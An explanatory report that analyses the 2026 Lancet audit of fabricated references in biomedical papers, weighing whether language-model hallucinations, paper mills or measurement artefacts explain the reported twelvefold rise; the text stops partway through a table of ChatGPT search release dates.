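# Did language models cause the twelvefold rise in fabricated biomedical citations?

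## The claim and what is needed to judge it

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's reference list whose title matches no existing publication. In May 2026, five researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University reported in the medical journal *The Lancet* that such references had become more than twelve times as common in biomedical papers since 2023, rising from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers. They linked the rise to language models, systems such as ChatGPT that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They also noted that their analysis could not determine the cause, according to *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026).

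Topaz is an associate professor at Columbia's School of Nursing and its Data Science Institute, where he leads a team that develops AI for healthcare. Two of his co-authors, Pallavi Gupta and Zhihong Zhang, work at the same nursing school. Nir Roguin is a physician at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center, and Laura-Maria Peltonen is an associate professor at the University of Eastern Finland. Their text is a three-page, peer-reviewed research letter, a short form that journals use for early findings. It contains new data from a single audit, but *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, presented it as a systematic review, a structured survey of all the earlier studies on a question. Three pages leave little room for methods, and in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows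 fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at the evidence-review organisation Cochrane, complained that the letter lacked detail.

### References, identifiers and paper mills

A reference gives the authors, title, journal and year of an earlier work so that a reader can find it and check the statement it supports. Bove (2026) explains in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that in medicine, clinical trials cite earlier studies, reviews pool the trials, guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors and nurses consult the guidelines when they choose a treatment. Hardly any of these doctors and nurses look up the earlier studies. Cohen and Yagel (2026) therefore hold in *Did you cite your sources?* that false entries in a bibliography cast doubt on the basis of the paper itself.

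Faulty references are not new. In systematic reviews cited by the Lancet paper, roughly a quarter of the references in medical journals contained some mistake. Most are reference errors, meaning that a real work is cited with a wrong year, a misspelt author or a wrong number. A careful reader can usually correct a reference error, but not a fabricated reference, because the paper it cites doesn't exist.

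The audit searched the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full-text biomedical articles. References can be checked on that scale because many of them carry an identifier that points to one publication. The two common kinds are the PubMed ID (PMID), which the library assigns to each record in its PubMed index, and the digital object identifier (DOI), which publishers register. A program can look up the identifier and compare the title on record with the title in the reference list. If the two have nothing in common, either somebody attached the wrong identifier to a real paper or the paper does not exist, and a search by title can then show which. A follow-up study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the typical suspect reference from the audit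 as having a plausible title and plausible authors but an identifier that leads to an unrelated article.

Paper mills come up in almost every discussion of the finding. A paper mill is a business that produces fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts and sells them, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the trade, reports that first and last author are the most expensive places. It also reports that mills once employed people with doctorates to put the articles together, and that AI now writes some of them.

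A language model with no database to search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by adding pieces that are likely given what came before. References are unusually regular text, made up of surnames and initials, a title, a journal, a year and some numbers. If an author asks for a source on wound healing after bowel surgery, the model produces a surname that often appears in papers on bowel surgery, then a title made of words common in such titles, then a journal that publishes such papers, and so on through the identifier. If a real paper appeared often enough in the training text, the likeliest continuation may well be the true reference. Otherwise the result is a composite, because no step checks whether the whole reference exists. Researchers call this a hallucinated reference. All 26 models that Topaz and colleagues later tested without web search produced some.

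### How strongly the authors blame language models

The authors' answer varies by source. In the letter, which CIDRAP quotes at some length, they name paper mills, intentional misconduct and the uncritical use of AI writing tools as possible sources of fabricated references. They then give two reasons to suspect language models. The first is that these systems are well known to invent references, with earlier studies finding that 30 to 69% of model-written biomedical references were fabricated. The second is timing. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with their help would reach PubMed Central from mid-2024 onward, when the rate began to rise sharply. But the authors also allow that busier paper mills, or changes in which journals the archive indexes, may have contributed. The Decoder's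 *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* summarizes their position as language models being a likely cause, with others not ruled out, which seems a fair reading.

The universities' press releases reported when the increase happened but left out explanations other than AI. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* places the sharpest increase from mid-2024, "coinciding with the rise of AI writing tools". That is literally correct, since the audit found only that the two coincided, but the release mentions neither paper mills nor misconduct, so readers are left with AI as the only explanation. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* goes further, describing a worrying shift "driven using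 artificial intelligence in academic writing". The phrase is missing a word, but it can hardly mean anything except that AI drove the shift. Neither release includes the caveat that the analysis could not determine cause.

Topaz's remarks to journalists fall between the letter and the press statements, and they vary. On the day of publication he told Retraction Watch that many of the affected papers with only one or two fabricated references were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. He also said that the problem was concentrated among large open-access publishers, where others had also seen paper mills cluster. He told Bove that AI was by now "highly associated" with the fabricated references, and Bove reported that not all of them came from AI. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) he called the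 increase a systemic shift, too large to be explained by sloppiness. Some headlines blamed AI without qualification, as in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Topaz gave his most careful answer in June, in an interview with the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, which 林 (2026) published as *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI breeding a crisis in biomedical research?"). The reporter asked whether AI, paper mills or weak journal review was mainly responsible for the rise. Topaz called the timing suggestive, but said the study had confirmed that the problem exists without settling its cause. He said that paper mills and changes in indexing and peer review had also pushed the rate up, and that no single cause explained the rise. These factors compound one another, he said, because false references from any source get into print only when journals fail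 to check. He added that AI had made it effortless to invent a reference and that existing checks were not designed to catch the result. Towards the end of the interview, however, he said the root of the problem was unchecked AI output entering the permanent literature. This is compatible with his earlier answer if he was describing what most needs fixing. His answers appeared in Chinese, so it would be unwise to read much into individual words.

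By September, Topaz and colleagues were assuming that language models were responsible for the fabricated references. They acknowledged that an audit of published papers cannot show which models produce such references, how often, or in what form.

The audit can support only the letter's version of the claim, but that version is too loose to test as it stands because its three sources of fabricated references overlap. "Paper mill" describes who made the manuscript, "misconduct" describes what the author intended, and "uncritical use of AI" describes a tool and a lapse. A mill can use ChatGPT, and so can a researcher who knows the references are false. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI and genomics, separates accidental fabrication from deliberate fraud. That distinction is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it does not show whether a language model wrote the reference.

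A more precise version of the claim is that most of the rise would not have happened without language models. This could be true even if many fabricated references had other origins. If the 2023 rate had continued, the 2.5 million papers in the audit would have contained about 1,000 fabricated references, but the team counted 4,046. The causal question is whether language models account for most of the roughly 3,000 additional references.

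### The order of events

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: the period that the audit covers begins.
- 2023: the fabrication rate stays flat at about four per 10,000 papers.
- Mid-2024: the rate begins to climb steeply.
- 18 February 2026: the audit period ends, with the rate at about 57 per 10,000.
- 7 May 2026: *The Lancet* publishes the letter.

The climb began roughly a year and a half after the first event. A publication lag of 100 to 200 days explains only part of that delay, so the authors' argument from dates also depends on researchers having been slow to adopt the new tools or to use them for references.

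### What would count as evidence

Timing comes first because it could rule out the claim. If fabricated references had begun to multiply before researchers had language models to write with, something else would have started the rise. Timing that fits the claim is weaker evidence for it than a mismatch would be against it, because much else changed in scientific publishing between 2022 and 2024, and any of those changes could also match a curve that bends in mid-2024. The fit would be stronger evidence if the rate also rose earliest in the fields and countries that adopted the tools earliest.

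The audit's greatest weakness is that it has no true baseline, because its data begin a month after ChatGPT's release. Its flat first year serves as a substitute, which is reasonable for early 2023, when most papers being published had been finished before ChatGPT existed, but becomes less so later in the year. Topaz told 林 that the older faults were mostly carelessness about real articles, such as wrong page numbers or misreported findings. He may well be right, but showing it requires examining reference lists from before November 2022 by the same method as the later ones.

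Experiments can test the proposed mechanism by measuring how often language models invent references, and for what kinds of request. They can therefore show whether models invent references often enough to explain the rise. If models hardly ever did so, even universal use could not produce a twelvefold increase. But experiments cannot show that a model invented any particular published reference, and a high rate in a test without web search may be a poor guide to what happens when an author uses a chatbot with search switched on.

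The form of the false references might connect the experiments to the published record. Those in the audit fit the topic of the citing paper, name real researchers and have believable dates, as one would expect from either a language model or a competent human forger. Form is evidence only to the extent that the two produce different references, so the useful details are those that a person inventing a reference by hand would have no reason to include.

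Known cases show how a false reference can get from a chatbot into a manuscript, which the statistics don't show. For example, an AI tool put a false reference into a text Topaz was preparing, and a journal editor caught it. Such a case proves that this happens, but not how many of the 4,046 fabricated references came from chatbots. Few authors publicly explain how theirs arose, and those who do have some interest in blaming software.

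Finally, the rival explanations have to be weak. To explain the rise, a rival source of fabricated references must have grown at the right time and by enough. Paper mills were in business long before 2023, and *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* gives estimates of between 1.5 and 5% for their share of the world's scientific literature. If their share and methods had stayed the same, their rate of false references would have too. To account for the rise, the mills must have expanded enormously or changed how they write. If they changed by starting to use language models, the rival explanation becomes a version of the original claim.

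## How the Lancet audit counted fabricated references

Topaz's team started with 125,615,773 references from 2,471,758 papers (HealthDay, 2026), or about 51 per paper. They ran these through a series of automatic checks, and the 4,046 that remained are the fabricated references. With over 125 million references, a program has to do nearly all the checking, so its rules determined which ones could be counted as fabricated.

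### The checks, step by step

PubMed Central keeps each article as an XML file, a text file whose labels let a program pick out the reference list and each reference's authors, title, journal, year and any identifiers. The team kept the roughly 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID and dropped the other 28.5 million, or 23%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the rule as a DOI or a PubMed ID, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only the PubMed ID. The team probably did require a PubMed ID, because that rule would exclude about the share of references that was dropped. Based on figures in *OpCitance* (Hsiao and Torvik, 2023), about 24% of in-text citations in the same archive had no PubMed ID as of May 2019.

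For each PubMed ID, the program fetched the record from PubMed and from Crossref, a registry where publishers record DOIs and article details, and scored how closely that record resembled the reference as printed in the citing paper. Topaz and colleagues used this kind of scoring in a later test of 26 language models. After standardizing capitalization and punctuation, they scored the similarity of two titles from 0 to 1 and treated 0.90 or more as a possible match.

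A low score is only weak evidence of fabrication, because authors shorten long titles and software misreads unusual ones. *uCite* (Fang, Salami and colleagues, 2025), a study of nine citation databases, describes a chemistry title beginning with a formula, which software cut to "In", the symbol for indium. The audit team therefore ran the flagged references through several filters. AI did part of this work. Retraction Watch quotes the letter as saying that the AI separated real fabrications from differences of format "such as informally abbreviated titles". Badalova and Mayr identify the AI as a language model.

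Finally, the program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four listed the paper, and as a reference error if at least one did. In news accounts that call all 97.1 million references "verified", the word means only that the program checked them.

An invented example shows how the rules work. Suppose a paper on shift work lists three references, each with a PubMed ID.

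| Title in the reference list | Title on record for that PubMed ID | Search by title | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin in night-shift nurses | Melatonin and sleep quality in night-shift nurses: a randomised trial | Not needed | Filters remove it as a shortened title |
| Bright light and alertness in ambulance crews | Hip fracture in retired dancers | Finds the paper under another PubMed ID | Reference error |
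| Caffeine timing and recovery sleep in junior doctors | Enamel wear in competitive swimmers | Finds nothing | Fabricated reference |

The ambulance and caffeine references look alike until the title search. Both have a believable title and a number that leads to something unrelated. Language models can produce either kind. In the later test, one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the PubMed ID of an orthodontics paper. The audit would class that as a reference error, so its count of 4,046 excludes some of the faulty references that language models can produce.

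So many checks are necessary because fabricated references are very rare. The team found one for every 24,000 references it checked. A test that wrongly flagged just one genuine reference in a thousand would have raised about 97,000 false alarms, and existing tools can do far worse. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 71 of which were genuine. RefChecker caught the most problem references but also flagged 36 of the genuine ones.

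Wrong PubMed IDs are also more common than invented papers. Fang and colleagues found about one unreliable link per 10,000 citations in PubMed Central, using data up to 2018. At that rate, about 9,700 of the 97.1 million references would cite a real paper with the wrong ID, more than twice the number that were fabricated. The title search has to identify nearly all of these papers as real.

### What the team found

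The 4,046 fabricated references were spread over 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch misprints the total as 4,406.) Of those papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references, and the other 246 had three or more. CIDRAP mistakenly reports that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two. The 246 papers must contain at least 738 of the fabricated references and could contain as many as 1,482, which is between 18 and 37% of the total.

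The rate for review articles was 16.7 per 10,000, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. CIDRAP calls these numbers fabrication rates. They fit the share of papers with a fabricated reference, which was 11.4 per 10,000 overall, if about one paper in eight was a review. That is somewhat above the 8% that Hsiao and Torvik counted among articles published from 2000 to 2019, but not implausible. The numbers can't be fabricated references per 10,000 papers, because that rate was 16.4 overall, which would require about 95% of all the papers to be reviews. If they are shares of papers, the gap between reviews and other papers may have little to do with their authors, because reviews usually cite more works and so have more chances to include a false one.

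The team also compared publishers, and reports on its website that one had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals in the data. Topaz declined to name publishers, telling Retraction Watch that raw rates would mislead without an adjustment for the number and type of papers each one has in PubMed. The audit also reveals little about subscription journals. Hsiao and Torvik found that the open-access part of PubMed Central leaves out most articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and the *BMJ* because they lack the necessary licences. The open-access part included 1,840 of the 120,232 *PNAS* articles in the archive in 2019.

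### What "twelvefold" measures

The share of papers affected counts a paper once, however many fabricated references it has, while the fabrication rate counts every fabricated reference. The two measures have grown by different amounts.

| Period | Papers affected | Affected papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025, whole year | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | not reported |
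| October to December 2025 | not reported | not reported | 51.3 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

From 2023 to early 2026, the share of papers affected rose about tenfold (2,828 divided by 277 is 10.2). Taking the 2023 fabrication rate as 4.0, that rate rose 12.8-fold by the last quarter of 2025 and 14.2-fold by early 2026. "More than twelvefold" therefore describes the rise in the fabrication rate up to the end of 2025, and CIDRAP uses it that way. The University of Eastern Finland writes that the number of fabricated references has grown more than twelvefold, which is a different measure because it also depends on how many papers are published.

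The fabrication rate grew faster than the share of papers affected because the average number of fabricated references in an affected paper rose from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026. This makes the rate sensitive to a few very bad papers. If papers appeared at a steady pace, each quarter had about 200,000 of them, and a single urology paper with 18 fabricated references among its 30 would raise that quarter's rate by almost one per 10,000 but hardly change the share of papers affected. The tenfold rise in that share is therefore the better guide to how many authors have begun to publish false references.

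Both figures compare the whole of 2023 with a few recent weeks or months. Between the full years 2023 and 2025, the share of papers affected rose about sixfold. If papers were published at a steady pace, about 280 affected papers appeared in 2023, 1,700 in 2025 and 380 in early 2026. Subtracting these from the published totals leaves roughly 400 for 2024, or very roughly one paper in 2,000, so most of the growth came in 2025. The counts are too large for chance to explain a tenfold rise.

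### False alarms and missed references

The team put the precision of its system at 91%, meaning that about nine in every hundred references it labelled as fabricated were not fabricated. At that rate, about 364 of the 4,046 references are false alarms and about 3,682 are fabricated. (The share of affected papers with one or two fabricated references is also 91%, but the two figures are unrelated.)

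The audit would count a real paper as fabricated only if the record behind the PubMed ID did not match the reference and the title search then missed the paper. In a later study that searched the same four databases, Topaz and colleagues acknowledged that they could misjudge a real paper if the databases did not index it or if the reference heavily reworded its title. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article found a small example of failed searches in the Lancet letter itself, where the Google Scholar links for two of the ten references returned no match.

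According to Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, the team validated its approach on 500 records. If these were a random sample of the flagged references, probably between about 88% and 94% of all flagged references were fabricated. That is accurate enough to estimate the total. The effect of the false alarms on the rise depends on when they occurred, which one overall figure does not show, but simple arithmetic gives a rough range.

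If the false alarms came from ordinary slips such as mangled titles, which were presumably about as common in 2023 as in 2026, they were probably spread evenly over the papers. The 364 false alarms in 2.47 million papers would then come to about 1.5 per 10,000 in every period. Subtracting them leaves 2.5 per 10,000 in 2023 and 55.4 in early 2026, so the true rise would be about 22-fold rather than 14-fold. The rise to the end of 2025 would be almost 20-fold. The correction is this large because it removes more than a third of the 2023 rate but less than 3% of the early 2026 rate.

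If instead 9% of the flagged references were false alarms in every period, the errors would cancel out and the rise would stay at 14-fold. The true rise would be smaller than reported only if false alarms had become a larger share of flagged references, which could happen if the newest papers cited more work not yet indexed in the databases. But there are too few false alarms to account for the whole rise. Even if all 364 had fallen in the last quarter of 2025, they would make up only about 18 of the 51.3 per 10,000, and the remaining 33 would still be eight times the 2023 rate. Checking precision separately for each year would narrow the range, but the 500 records are probably too few for that, since a random sample of 500 flagged references would include only about 40 from 2023.

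The team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught, and Practical Neurology lists this among the audit's limitations. Recall would be hard to measure by checking the references that the system passed, because fabrications are so rare that someone could check thousands without finding one. It would take less work to plant known fabrications among genuine references and count how many the system caught. This test would also show whether the language model in the filters threw out actual fabrications along with the shortened titles, which a check of precision cannot detect.

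Unknown recall does less harm to the rise than to the total. The relation is:

true rise = measured rise × (later precision ÷ earlier precision) × (earlier recall ÷ later recall)

If the system caught 5% of fabricated references every year, the real total would be about twenty times the number of true cases it found, but the measured rise would be correct. A change in recall, the share of fabricated references the system caught, would distort the measured rise. For example, if recall was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2026, a measured 14-fold rise would correspond to a true sevenfold rise.

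### How an invented paper gets a real PubMed ID

The requirement that each reference have a PubMed ID reduces recall the most. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) assigns no ID to a paper that does not exist, so the system could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's ID. The 28.5 million references that the team dropped included any fabricated ones with no identifier or only an invented DOI.

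Most of those 28.5 million are no doubt real. Fang and colleagues note that works missing from PubMed are often books, conference abstracts and articles in journals it doesn't cover. If fabricated references were as common among the dropped references as among the rest, about 1,200 of the dropped ones would be fabricated. They are probably much more common there, because a PubMed search for a non-existent paper should normally find nothing. The commenter who makes this point on Retraction Watch cites a 2025 article in *Applied Materials Today* in which at least nine references appear to be hallucinated, with placeholder authors such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and plausible DOIs that lead nowhere. The audit could not have caught this article anyway, because the journal is outside PubMed Central. Checks that do not depend on identifiers give much higher figures. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate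 of 0.27% for PubMed Central in 2025, at least twenty times what the audit's rate for late 2025 implies.

For some of the 4,046 references that carry another paper's number, the author may have supplied the number, either by copying a complete reference from a language model or by making the number up. A made-up number will often belong to a real article, because PubMed numbers its records sequentially and most numbers within the range are in use. The result would look like the references that Topaz and colleagues describe.

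However, the same commenter doubts that many journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, and suspects that publishers or PubMed Central added most of them. Evidence about the archive partly supports this. NCBI (2013), the branch of the library that runs PubMed Central, explains in its handbook that publishers deposit the XML files and that the archive does not correct their text. The archive also searches articles for references to PubMed records, but it stores the results in a separate database. Hsiao and Torvik compared the PubMed IDs in the article files with the library's own citation data, and found that in 71% of articles at least one ID appeared in only one of the two sources. The Lancet team took its references from the article files, so the PubMed IDs it relied on probably came mostly from publishers. However, NCBI now keeps the handbook online only as a historical document.

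Matching software should not match an invented paper to a real one. In 2005 NLM told users that its links from reference lists to PubMed would omit items that PubMed lacked or that authors had cited improperly. But real references contain so many mistakes that a matching program has to tolerate some differences between a reference and the article's record. NLM's *Two Citation Styles*, a guide to labelling references, lists details that identify an article, including the journal, volume, first page, first author and year. A fabricated reference that names a real journal with a believable volume and page can agree with a real article on several of these.

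Publishers' software could produce a false match. The software company Inera says its Edifix program uses "fuzzy matching" to find the PubMed IDs of journal articles. Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*, a help page for its eXtyles program, gives an example in which the program found a PubMed record whose title "differed significantly" from the author's. The program leaves a comment to warn the editor, but an editor in a hurry could overlook it. Genuine references can also be matched to the wrong article. Fang and colleagues describe one that two citation databases linked to a different article after its author typed volume 21 of the *Journal of Neurochemistry* instead of volume 22.

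Comparing the journal named in each of the 4,046 references with the journal of the article its PubMed ID leads to would largely settle whether the IDs were made up or came from a matching program. An ID made up by an author or a language model could lead to an article in any journal from any year. A matching program would usually choose an article from the journal named in the false reference, often from the same volume. The team's statement that the IDs lead to unrelated papers fits made-up IDs slightly better, but two articles in the same general medical journal can also be unrelated.

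Where the numbers came from affects how far the audit can be trusted on the cause of the rise. If authors and language models supplied them, the system mainly caught fabricated references that were written with a number. A person who invents a reference by hand rarely has a reason to add one, but a language model may do so as part of the format. The audit would then have missed many of the older, handmade fabrications, and twelvefold would overstate the growth in fabricated references of all kinds. If publishers' software attached the numbers, the measured rate would depend partly on how loosely that software matches references. The rate could rise because more publishers had adopted lenient software, even if authors were inventing no more references than before.

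Neither possibility is likely to account for the whole rise. If the rate of fabrication had stayed constant, recall would have had to increase about fourteenfold between 2023 and early 2026 to produce the measured rise, and there is no sign of such a large change in how references get their PubMed IDs. A doubling of recall is more plausible, but it would still leave a sevenfold rise unexplained.

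## Whether the timing fits the spread of language models

According to the letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, AI-assisted papers "would appear in PubMed Central from mid-2024 onward", after a publication delay of 100 to 200 days. Topaz told 林 that such papers began to appear in large numbers from mid-2024. The letter's claim is about when AI-assisted papers first came out, which can be checked from dates alone, but checking Topaz's claim requires a count of the papers written or edited with a language model's help each year.

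### Publication delay

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A paper submitted that day and published 100 to 200 days later would have come out between 10 March and 18 June 2023, about a year before the fabrication rate began to climb. The letter's calculation works only if the delay is counted from near the end of 2023. Counting from 31 December 2023 gives a publication date between 9 April and 18 July 2024. The letter says language models became widely available in "late 2022 and 2023", which allows that starting point, but ChatGPT had been available for thirteen months by the end of 2023.

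A fair estimate for a typical paper is 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, though many take longer. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Torres, 2026) covers 7.8 million articles in PubMed. The median time from submission to acceptance was 94 days for articles with a male first author and 101 for those with a female first author, and neither changed much between 2003 and 2024. Journals then need time to publish what they accept. *Time to Publication in Medical Education Journals*, which covers 2019 to 2022, reports median times from submission to publication that range from 41 days at one journal to 327.5 at another, with 193.5 at the large *BMC Medical Education*. Among 57 journals in *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy*, the range was 35 to 353 days.

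Authors also need time to write. *Re-analysis of the current status of clinical trial registration in China* compares dates for 94 papers, a small and specialised sample. Of these, 53 were submitted within three months of the end of the data search, and 14 were submitted more than six months after it. A slow paper that was started on the day of ChatGPT's release, took six months to write and spent 353 days at the journal would have come out in May 2024.

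However, publication delays cannot explain the late start, because the papers with the shortest delays would still have appeared early. If authors had begun submitting papers with invented references as soon as they had ChatGPT, delays of 35 to 353 days would have produced a gradual rise beginning in early 2023. The audit instead found no rise for a year, then a steep one that was still going on in 2026.

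Authors can post papers on preprint servers without waiting for a journal, so if journal delays had set the date of the rise, preprints should have shown it three to six months earlier. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the start of the steepest rise at mid-2024 on three preprint servers as well as in PubMed Central. Publication delay therefore explains little of the gap, and the letter's argument has to rest on something else that happened between early 2023 and mid-2024.

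### How many papers were AI-assisted

Slow adoption is the obvious possible explanation. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated how many papers were AI-assisted in the open-access archive that the Lancet audit searched. They used 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion.

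Language models favour certain words. Kobak and colleagues had earlier found 379 words that became markedly more common in PubMed abstracts in 2024 and could occur in a paper on any subject, such as "these", "potential" and "delves". For each word, Holzwarth and colleagues calculated the share of papers that used it at least once. They fitted a straight line to the shares for 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025 to estimate how common the word would have been without language models.

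In abstracts from December 2025, for example, "these" should have appeared in 33% but appeared in 50%. The excess of 17 percentage points understates the number of AI-assisted abstracts, because some of them would have contained "these" anyway. To correct for this, let *q* be the observed share of abstracts with the word, *p* the share expected in human writing, *m* the share in AI-assisted writing, and *β* the proportion of abstracts that are AI-assisted. Then:

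q = (1 − β)p + βm

β = (q − p) ÷ (m − p)

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but a share cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the divisor as large as possible and so gives a minimum for *β*:

β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

For "these", that is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or at least 25% of abstracts.

The true figure is higher, since many AI-assisted abstracts do not contain the word "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a whole set. With a large enough set, almost every AI-assisted text contains one of the words, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true figure. But if the set is too large, almost every human text contains one too, and the division becomes unstable. They tried 19 versions of the set, discarded those with a large standard error, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum. In tests on simulated documents with known answers,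 the method was within two percentage points every time.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures are highest for full papers because AI help in any part counts, and for the same reason long sections are more likely to be counted than short ones. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimated share with AI help was 68% for discussions, 59% for introductions and 32% for methods. Authors therefore seem to use models most in the discussion, where they cite a good deal of earlier work to compare with their own results.

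The estimate for 2025 was 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 80% in Taiwan, compared with 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. Countries where most people speak English as their first language averaged 37%, and the rest averaged 72%. Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed set of words for all countries, so some of these figures may be too low.

The method depends on how well the straight line predicts how people would have written in 2025. People may have picked up the models' vocabulary by reading it, which would inflate the estimate, or may avoid words that now look like a sign of AI, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but expect both to be small next to direct editing by models. Their figures are higher than most others. Earlier studies that reported only the excess frequency of certain words put the share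 at 12 to 16% in 2024, but this method gives a minimum. Siler, using a different method on papers from four publishers, estimated 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. His figures are lower than Holzwarth and colleagues', but the growth is similar.

A more important limit here is that vocabulary does not show what the author asked the model to do. A paper counts the same whether ChatGPT corrected its grammar or supplied its bibliography.

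Even so, the estimates make it unlikely that slow adoption explains the whole delay. Holzwarth and colleagues dated papers by publication, so their figures already account for the time spent at journals. They found that AI-assisted writing increased from early 2023 and appeared in about one in five papers published that year, well before mid-2024.

### Comparing the two curves

The share of AI-assisted papers grew about 4.7-fold between 2023 and the end of 2025, from 19% to 89%. If fabricated references had grown at the same pace, their rate would have risen from 4 per 10,000 papers to about 19. The audit found 51.3, a 12.8-fold increase. If all the fabricated references came from AI-assisted papers, each such paper would on average have contained about 2.7 times as many in late 2025 as in 2023.

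That multiplier is rough. The estimate of 19% has a standard error of five points, and moving it up or down by that much gives a multiplier between 2.0 and 3.5. Abstracts alone show faster growth in AI use, from 9% to 68%, which would lower the multiplier to 1.7. The samples also differ, because Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with the four standard sections. This excluded most review articles, which were affected more often than other papers in the audit. If review authors took up language models faster than other authors did, the true mismatch is smaller.

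The multiplier rises if not every fabricated reference came from an AI-assisted paper. Suppose false alarms and references invented by hand made up a constant 2 per 10,000 papers. The rest would then have grown from 2 to 49.3 per 10,000, and each AI-assisted paper would have to contain more than five times as many fabricated references as before.

The table compares the share of papers affected across whole years to show where the mismatch lies. The 2024 figure is the rough remainder calculated earlier, so the last column for that year is rough too.

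| Year | AI-assisted papers | Affected papers per 10,000 | Affected papers per 10,000 AI-assisted papers, if all were AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 3.5 | 18 |
| 2024 | 52% | about 5 | about 10 |
| 2025 | 77% | 21.8 | 28 |

In 2024 the share of papers written with AI assistance nearly tripled, but the share with fabricated references rose by less than half. In 2025 the AI-assisted share rose by half, while the share with fabricated references roughly quadrupled. If a constant share of papers were flagged because of false alarms or references that people made up without AI, subtracting those papers would make the 2025 jump even larger. The rise in fabricated references therefore doesn't closely track the spread of AI-assisted writing. If language models were responsible, authors must have started to use them differently, or the models or the checks on them must have changed.

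### Why the rise came late and then so fast

How many false references from language models get into print depends on three quantities:

hallucinated references in print = references that authors take from models × share that the models invent × share that nobody catches

Correcting grammar normally leaves references unchanged, so early use of ChatGPT as a copy-editor would have produced many AI-assisted papers but few false references. A later shift towards asking it for sources would have increased the number of false references without much change in the papers' vocabulary. The two uses are not strictly separate, since Topaz told 林 that the false reference in his own text came from a chatbot he was using only to polish a commentary. Even so, this shift is the most plausible explanation offered for the delay.

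Some evidence supports such a shift, though most of it comes too late to explain the beginning of the rise. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports on a study of consumer ChatGPT accounts in which messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of the total between July 2024 and July 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, writing fell from 36% to 24% over about the same period. These are general users, few of whom were writing papers. Also, at the usual delay, papers that came out at the start of July 2024 went to journals between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024, before the study's data begin.

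Surveys show that using AI to find literature had become common among researchers by 2025. In Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, 61% of respondents used AI mainly to find recent research, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort recent health informatics papers into AI-assisted and other papers. The AI-assisted papers cited more references, on a wider range of topics. We would expect this if authors had used models to find sources, but authors with longer reference lists may instead be more willing to use AI.

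Web addresses are more direct evidence. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), a study of computing conferences, found a reference to a real source whose address ended in a tag naming ChatGPT, in a paper whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. A Google Scholar search in early 2026 found nearly 17,000 articles with a link that ChatGPT had generated. These links show that many authors get sources from ChatGPT, and the conference example shows that authors who declare help with grammar may not disclose this. But the search total covers all years together, so it doesn't show when the practice began or how it grew.

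In a related explanation, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came later than AI-assisted writing because chatbots only later gained web search and research agents, which are programs that search for sources and write a report with citations. We can check this against the release dates of OpenAI's products. The last column of the table adds 100 to 200 days to each release date.

| Feature | Release | Expected in journals |
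|---|---|---|
| SearchGPT prototype, for a limited number of users | July 2024 | October 2024 to February 2025 |
| ChatGPT search, for paying users | 31 October 2024 | February to May 2025 |
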